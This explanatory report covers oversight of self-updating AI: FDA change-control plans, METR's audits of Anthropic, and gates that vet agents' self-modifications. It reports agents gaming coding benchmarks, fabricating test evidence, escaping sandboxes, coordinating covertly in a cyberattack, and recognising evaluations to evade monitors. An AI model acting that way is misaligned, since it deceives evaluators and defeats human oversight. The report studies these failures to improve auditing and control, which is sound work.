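Testing also becomes harder when each hospital's copy learns from its own patients. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients with a disease in a year and its local version detects every case. By the zero-failure bound, that version could still miss up to 14% of cases. Combining results from many hospitals would give a larger sample, but the results would come from different versions.

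Reusing test data for frequent updates also makes the results less reliable. Suppose 20 bad updates each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers can reduce this risk by testing on new patients or by demanding stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows. Under the guidance, manufacturers who reuse test data should explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but they can choose the method.

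### Few plans, and few public numbers

Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found these plans in only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a missed opportunity and could not identify why manufacturers rarely use the plans. One likely obstacle is that a manufacturer must already know, when it applies, what it will change later.

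The researchers also checked what the public could learn about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. But a public document can mention all of these and still omit important numbers. The FDA's summary of Fibresolve's plan describes the testing, but gives neither the 10-point margin nor the size of the test set. The only comparison it mentions is with the prior version. For version 2, the prior version was the original, so this made no difference, but it could for version 3.

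### What happens to patients after approval

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*. Evidence of how well they work in practice is limited. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, cites a review of 691 devices that found a randomised trial was cited for 1.6% of them and effects on patients' health were reported for under 1%. Manufacturers recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly over software defects.

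Regulators may have more evidence than the public does. The researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* note that the FDA also receives reports from manufacturers, so the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". They see the lack of transparency as a separate problem, because doctors choosing a device cannot read those reports.

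But the FDA's own information also has a gap. According to *AEGIS*, its database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. Fibresolve already misses more than half of the cases in its test. If its sensitivity fell from 45% to 35% after hospitals bought new scanners, each additional miss would look like an ordinary inconclusive result. To detect the drop, someone would have to compare many results with patients' final diagnoses, which may take months. Malek reports in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA asked the public in September 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in use.

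### Europe's exception for changes determined in advance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects either compliance with the Act or the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment.

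*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe those changes. The EU's separate medical device law also applies, and it has no concept that corresponds directly to "substantial modification". Under that law, the independent bodies that certify devices oversee changes. A change could therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still need a new check under the device law.

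According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. The reform would add change control plans to EU device law, but only for changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate theirs.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

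### Changes nobody listed

In one sense, the FDA already approves changes that nobody has listed, since no one can predict how retraining will alter a model's weights. The FDA can still accept the retrained model because the plan fixes the device's purpose, the training method and the test. This works well for Fibresolve, which gives one of two answers, so sensitivity and specificity cover most of the ways it can be wrong.

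A hypothetical example in the FDA's guidance shows a limit of this approach. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. Retraining leaves the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. The two planned measurements would not have revealed the new ability. If a system chose its own changes, it could acquire harmful abilities that its planned tests missed in the same way.

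In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different standard for the correct answers. Its plan allows the retraining, but the manufacturer must make a new submission because the test has changed. Changes to the plan generally require a new submission too, so the manufacturer cannot lower the pass mark on its own.

A self-revising system would need the same separation, but the law alone could not provide it, because the penalties that discourage a manufacturer from altering a test would not deter software. Engineers would have to put the test data, the pass mark and the release mechanism in a protected core, meaning the constraints and checking machinery that the system cannot alter. The plan would still control only what the test measures.

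*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) nevertheless presents change control plans as the main regulatory route for medical agents that modify themselves. That route is plausible for an agent with one narrow, measurable task. An agent that takes a patient's history, orders tests and adjusts drugs can fail in far more ways, so two or three error rates would be weak evidence of whether a revision was safe.

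The FDA has begun to consider such systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be risky while the FDA's adverse-event reports still miss gradual decline in device performance.

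Developers also use AI models as judges to pick the best version of a medical system. If the same judge selects a change and then grades it, the system may score higher without getting better at treating patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence, mostly from preprints, that models trained on medical scoring guides learn to exploit them, and that judges from different model families make some of the same errors. A second AI judge may therefore be a weak check on the first. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate an AI that supervises another, but does not specify what evidence a change selected by an AI judge would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change under the plan's modification protocol.

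## External audits of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, can go wrong in far more ways than a device like Fibresolve. Many researchers worry most about a model causing a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes, but this has never happened. Developers therefore write documents that resemble safety cases, and a few outside organisations have begun to check them. One of these, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an argument by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in October 2026.

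### What Anthropic claimed

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model has goals or habits its developer did not intend. The rating covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including some it had not released. The previous report had rated the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is.

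The argument consists of eight claims.

| Subject | What Anthropic claimed |
|---|---|
| Ability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Tendencies | Known misalignment would do little harm; severe hidden misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely; severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts would do little harm |
| Safeguards | They would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind |
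| Completeness | The list of threats is sufficient, and the risk that someone misaligns a model on purpose is low |

The "very unlikely" in the second row rests on four weaker claims. Anthropic argued that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each made pervasive hidden misalignment unlikely. It also argued that its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and its knowledge of how it had trained the current models each made such misalignment "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four claims justify "very unlikely" only if they are largely independent. If a model can hide its goals from the tests, earlier models may have hidden theirs too, and the claims based on tests and on earlier models would both fail.

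### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, although METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This last criticism is the most damaging, because a method that would return "low" whether the risk was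 low or high provides no evidence about the risk.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited does not last as models improve. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a severe hidden misalignment, a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail, and a 2% chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 25 times higher, at 1%, even if alignment and the safeguards are no worse. The increase could be larger still, because a more capable model may also be better at hiding its goals and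 getting around the safeguards.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's previous report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Anthropic was expected to revise the argument in its public report in response, but the risk rating stayed the same.

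### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Reviewers who see only a company's own document cannot tell what it omits. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

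OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it |
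| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) put the missing veto in the headline. The lack of a veto is a real improvement, but the right to redact may matter more in practice. On 5 November METR published its first work under high access, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks,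 computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Readers can see that range but not most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since faster competitors could make the field more dangerous, but a company that only wanted to keep its commercial secrets would give the same one. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence affected. It was also free to publish an unwelcome judgement in its *Review of the "Risks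 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued six weeks earlier that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the evaluators' reasoning for themselves. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The November assessment falls well short of this standard, through no fault of METR's. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a partial remedy, in which the public gets a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets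 the full one.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a very meaningful check on the company. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

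METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment apart from free use of the company's models, so it had less reason to please Anthropic than the auditors in Gujarat had to please the plants that chose and paid them. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But METR needs access to do its work, and a company that pays no fee can still withhold access. METR also had no authority to make Anthropic act on its criticism.

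METR now works inside both companies, which creates a less obvious problem. It can compare them more easily than any other outsider can, but any blind spot in its methods will affect its findings about both.

### What an audit of one model misses

Testers usually examine one model in one configuration, with a particular set of instructions, tools and permissions. The same model may be harmless in a chat window but dangerous with access to a company's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, calls the typical mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor judges a whole system by only a part or a simplified version of it.

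An incident in July 2026 shows how large such an error can be. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Even a thorough test of a single agent would not have revealed the message board.

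Safeguards can also fail while the model stays the same. The ai.rud.is post reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk for that period. An auditor who questions the model may miss such a gap. Finding it requires checking what the classifier covered over those months, much as a financial auditor tests whether an approval control operated all year.

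Timing causes another error, because companies often test a model shortly before release, although their own staff may have been using it for weeks or months with wider permissions than customers get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead assessed the risk from the agents that each company was using internally during one month. In a later progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic assessments of this kind a much more promising way to assess misalignment than testing a single model at its public release.

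### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after different amounts of work. Brundage and his co-authors therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust.

At level 1, which the authors describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The authors recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an examination of the whole organisation. The authors propose it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 3, auditors take even fewer assumptions for granted. At level 4, they can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything that matters.

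The paper describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. No current audit of a frontier company can therefore rule out serious deception by that company, and auditors who rely on the models' behaviour also have to consider deception by the models.

By these definitions, METR's October review looks like level 1 or less, since the reviewers saw only one document. Its work inside Anthropic is closer to level 2, although it covered one subject rather than the whole company. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work and influence if companies adopted it. Organisations that sell or perform audits are not ideal judges of how much auditing is enough, though this interest doesn't make the levels wrong.

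### Findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that every finding state the assumptions it depends on. If one of these validity conditions stopped holding, the finding would lapse automatically and the auditor would have to reassess it. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, review major changes when they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight.

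METR's October conclusion would need such a condition, because it depended mainly on what the models could not yet do. The review appeared 97 days after the date the risk rating applied to. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, those 97 days brought more than six months of progress at the old pace. A suitable condition might be that no model in use scores above a stated level on tests of hacking and long unsupervised work. In November Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk as low too, but METR's review does not cover that model.

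The weak point is detecting that a condition has failed, since the company usually knows first. A condition would also never fail if it were tied to a saturated test, one on which models already score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated.

### The White House accord and the state laws

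On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. It also reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

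The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards for the controls. This order may be harmless, since hiring takes time, but each company will probably negotiate the scope of the audit, the auditor's access and the right to publish before there is a common standard to cite. Anthropic's description of the pledge also allows for different kinds of review, because it refers to "independent external auditors or evaluators". An evaluator might test one model for a week, while an auditor might spend months inside the company.

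State laws are binding but slower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, but Congress could override the requirement before then. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have displaced significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

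Neither the accord nor the Illinois law settles what standard an auditor should apply. A financial auditor has a definition of a material weakness and must issue an adverse opinion on finding one. An AI auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety policy, but the company can rewrite that policy. Between its two risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons for both changes, but a medical device maker could not change its own acceptance criteria in this way without going back to the FDA. Some standards exist for auditors' working conditions. METR (2025) mentions AEF-1, which METR's staff helped write and which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Such a standard can establish that an evaluator was able to investigate freely, but it does not define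 which findings are acceptable.

It is equally unclear who will oversee the auditors. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so the PCAOB can inspect the firm that audits its accounts, but nobody inspects the people who examine its AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

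### For and against a voluntary scheme

The best argument for voluntary audits is that nobody yet knows how to design good compulsory ones. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. A law that demanded verification now might produce certificates backed by little evidence. Cotra proposes that outsiders form hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do, with standards developed from what they find. Voluntary access lets them do this work now, whereas the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

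The case against a voluntary scheme is that a company can end the arrangement, narrow its scope or choose a more lenient evaluator just when an honest one is about to report something expensive for the company. The scheme also does not bind developers who never signed, and a bad result has no required consequences. A nuclear plant gets extra oversight when inspectors rate a finding white, but an AI company can carry on as before after a critical review.

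Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of an audit. Voluntary access is a good start for learning what to measure, and METR's work has already revealed facts that the companies' own reports obscured. But it offers very little protection against a company that wants to hide something. Lawmakers could guarantee access, protect the right to publish and forbid companies to choose their auditors without first deciding how to test for misalignment, just as the Gujarat trial reformed auditing without a new way of measuring smoke.

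### When a model suspects a test

Even when an auditor is fully independent and has complete access, the model may detect that it is being audited. Anthropic lists this evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument and concedes that it may be more common than the company believes. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the results of the company's alignment tests.

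The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own tests found that Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

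Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. By the zero-failure bound, an auditor can exclude a failure rate above 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and from those the auditor can exclude only failure rates above 7.2%.

This calculation could be too harsh, because a model may note the possibility of a test without being convinced of it, and then behave as it would have anyway. It could also be too lenient. A model may suspect a test without writing that down, in which case fewer than 40 of the trials are informative. The 40 may also be the easiest ones, since an elaborate temptation is more likely to look like a trap.

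Anthropic's sandbox tests show how hard it is to interpret an improvement. The company gave its models a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The new model might be safer, or it might be better at recognizing the test. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but had almost the same rate, 3.3%. This is some evidence that the improvement is real, though unspoken suspicion could account for part of it.

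In principle, a model's behaviour in tests would be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere if it suspected a test just as often during ordinary work. Auditors would then be relying on a mistake that the model could correct at any time. Mistaking real use for a test is also dangerous, since a model that takes a real server for a simulated one may do things to it that it would otherwise avoid.

### Realistic tests, real use and the inside of the model

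One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI did this in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million conversations. Its predictions of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The method could not detect behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service handling a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily.

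Conversations are much easier to imitate than an agent's working environment, because an agent may read years of email, query databases and notice that a supposed colleague never replies. Using real systems is the simplest way to make the environment convincing, but then the agent can do real damage. Anthropic found in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some during evaluations, so it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a sensible precaution, but the lack of live access also gave the models another way to recognise a test.

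Auditors can avoid simulations by studying what models do in actual use, as engineers at West Virginia University did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models, partly by reviewing records afterwards and partly by blocking certain actions before they happen. This evidence is only as good as the monitoring, which METR's reviewers thought was weaker than it looked. An auditor could test the monitoring by planting fake violations in the records and counting how many the company catches. Studying real use also reveals problems only after they occur, which is acceptable for small, frequent misbehaviour that a company can learn from, but not for a catastrophe.

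Researchers can also examine patterns in a model's internal activity. Some of these correspond to recognisable ideas, and one may represent the idea that the model is being tested. Researchers can suppress that pattern, run the test again and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes experiments of this kind. In some of them, the model misbehaved more often when its awareness of the test was suppressed. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on what the model writes down. To obtain it, an outside auditor must either have access to the model's weights or rely on the company to run the experiment.

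If the model behaves the same after the suppression, the result is harder to interpret. The model may behave well whether or not it is being tested, or the researchers may have suppressed only one of several patterns it uses to detect a test. Suppression can also disrupt other parts of the model's reasoning, so bad behaviour during the experiment might be a side effect. Auditors can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns to the same degree and comparing the results. They would have to repeat the work for each new version, because retraining can change which patterns the model uses to detect tests.

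## AI agents that rewrite their own rules: checking each change before it takes effect

Auditors can retest each new version of a model only if they know it exists, and a self-revising system may create several versions in an afternoon. Researchers have therefore built gates that hold back each change until a program or person outside the system has checked it. Most of these gates date from 2026, and their own developers produced most of the evidence for them.

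### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for an AI agent, because the value of a change such as a new search tool depends on how the underlying model uses it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

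The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. The system then tests the resulting agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. Every agent that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because one of its descendants may do better.

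After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a more precise editing tool. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, so its improvements were not specific to SWE-bench.

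Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents on their coding scores alone, so gains in those scores are not evidence of safety. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents raised their scores by interfering with a measurement instead of fixing the fault it measured. The researchers discovered this from the record of code changes.

The agents could not change the model's weights, the archive or the method of choosing parents. These formed a rudimentary protected core, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions might change them too. They also mention the idea of an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

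All of this happened in a sandbox, where a bad change wasted little more than computing time. Some later agents have less room for error. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Testing only the newest version may also miss how it affects later ones. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

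### One approved change to a voting rule

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a smaller experiment at the Spanish bank Santander, which tested a change to the rules by which several AI models reach a joint decision. Six AI modules judged six designs for a protocol that lets computers agree even when some of them are faulty. All six designs already met the basic requirements. None passed when any module could veto a design, but all six passed when only the average score counted.

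The modules then wrote an intermediate set of rules, under which two designs passed. After reviewing the result, they proposed new values for some thresholds, and three designs passed. To adopt the change, the system had to pass checks on its declared invariants, which are properties that must hold in every version. For example, no design could pass without meeting the basic requirements, and every deliberation had to end. At least four of the six modules also had to approve the change. The invariants held, five modules approved, and the old version remained available.

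The experiment was one run with one change, and it raised the number of designs that passed from two to three. Nobody established that the third design deserved to pass, so the increase may not be an improvement. The modules that proposed the change also voted on it, and nobody tested a module that was trying to manipulate the outcome. The researchers checked the invariants by inspecting logs but did not prove that they would always hold. The experiment shows that current models can carry out such a procedure once, which is roughly what de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz claim.

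### How a change gate works

A company might have an AI agent that orders office supplies and is allowed to spend up to $500 a month without asking anyone. The agent keeps a file of instructions for itself. After a late delivery, it proposes a new instruction to prefer suppliers that promise next-day delivery.

The gate first freezes the proposal, so the agent cannot edit it after the check, and keeps it out of the live instructions. A separate program then compares it with the protected core, which here might contain the spending limit, a ban on paying into a new bank account without a phone call, and the gate's own code. The gate rejects any proposal that would alter any of these, however useful it is.

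Next, the checker tests the change on held-out cases that no one, including the agent, has used to develop it. These tests have to cover more than the problem that prompted the proposal, since a preference for next-day delivery could prevent late orders but double the price of paper. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires that a change improve at least one chosen goal by a worthwhile margin and weaken no protected ability by more than a stated margin. The developer must set both margins before the tests. If the agent learns the results and revises its proposal, the checker needs new cases.

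An automatic judge may give an agent a higher score for a change in writing style that doesn't improve the work. Lonkar therefore checks the automatic scores by having a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, score a sample of results for every proposal. This is expensive, and Lonkar has tried the method only in a statistical simulation.

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler gate on working agents. When an agent ran into trouble on a task, it wrote itself a rule, and the gate replayed earlier sessions with the rule in force. The gate rejected 383 rules this way. Of these, 211 (55%) improved on the original failure but made something else worse, so a gate that tested only for the original failure would have accepted them.

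Some of the 211 may have been false alarms, because the gate replayed at most five sessions in each round and an agent can do worse on a second attempt without any new rule. Even if half were false alarms, the side effects would be common enough to justify the extra tests. The gate also retests the whole set of accepted rules, because two rules that work separately may conflict.

If a proposal passes, an authorised person or program commits it by copying it into the live instructions. The agent must not hold the credentials to do this. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) lets a system tighten its own policy automatically but requires a person to approve any loosening. This saves reviewers a lot of time, but some tightenings are harmful. If the purchasing agent cut its message limit from 20 a day to two, its policy would be stricter, but it might fail to report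 a fraud.

Finally, the gate records the proposal, the test results and the decision, and keeps the old version so the company can restore it. Soni makes the record tamper-evident with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole record could recalculate every hash, so an outsider should keep a copy of the latest hash.

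### Two gates and what they inspect

Nidus (Gorinevski, 2026) checks the changes that AI agents propose to a software project. It keeps the project's requirements, design, test records and rules in one structured file, and saves a change only if the resulting file satisfies the rules. For instance, it rejects a new requirement that isn't linked to any part of the design. Agents can also propose changes to the rules, except for rules marked immutable. In a short test, Nidus accepted a new immutable rule, enforced it on the next change and then rejected an attempt to remove it.

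In another test, Gorinevski tried to remove 49 items from a sample project one at a time, and Nidus blocked 32 of the removals. It allowed all five attempts to remove a connection between components, because no rule covered connections. It also allowed each of the ten rules to be removed, because the sample project had not marked them as immutable. Gorinevski has since added a rule about connections, and the real project marks its rules as immutable. Both gaps came from the list of rules, so even a flawless checking program would have allowed the same removals.

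Agents can also submit fabricated evidence to a gate. Gorinevski counted 78 such incidents during development, some for features the agents had never tested. Nidus now runs the tests itself and records the result in the same step. Its users must still trust the checking program, the software that runs the tests and the people who write the rules. So far, only one organisation has used Nidus.

*Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language for AI workflows that places the check at the point where data becomes a running program. An agent can freely draft a new version of itself, because a draft cannot do anything until it runs. To run the draft, the agent must submit it to an inspector, which lists the powers the program would need, the AI models it would call and its expected cost, and compares these with a policy. In one example, a program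 that classifies text proposes switching to a stronger model because its confidence is below 70%. If the inspector approves the change, a ledger records the hashes of both versions, the differences between them and the evidence for the change.

The inspector examines the program's structure but cannot predict its behaviour in general, because Rice's theorem rules out any method that could decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Inspecting structure misses a lot in AI agents, because much of their programming consists of plain-language instructions to a model. Suppose a refund agent replaces "refund only with a receipt" with "refund on request". The new version needs the same powers and the same model, so the inspector would find nothing wrong. Users must therefore trust whoever wrote the policy to have anticipated what matters. They must also trust that no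 draft can run without passing inspection, which McCann supports with computer-checked proofs.

### Restoring the old rule

Tallam argues that restoring an old version of an agent's instructions often doesn't fully undo a mistake. An instruction influences what the agent notices and stores in memory, and those memories may later become training data. Restoring the old instruction leaves the memories and the training as they are.

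Tallam tested this by replacing an agent's instruction to be careful with one to be decisive, letting the agent collect memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restoring the original instruction. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers reflected the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 with the new instruction and the memories, then fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so 3.4 points of the 5-point rise (68%) remained.

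The experiment used only five tasks and one family of models. In a follow-up with ten tasks and models from two companies, the models' answers also stayed far from the original ones after the restoration. But the memories in that test were generic technical questions and answers, so any extra text might have shifted the models' answers just as much.

The weights did not change in either experiment, so deleting the memories as well would have given the model exactly its original input. A gate should therefore save and restore the instructions, memories and settings together. But restoring old memories also erases everything useful the agent has learned since, which gives a company a reason to delay the restoration.

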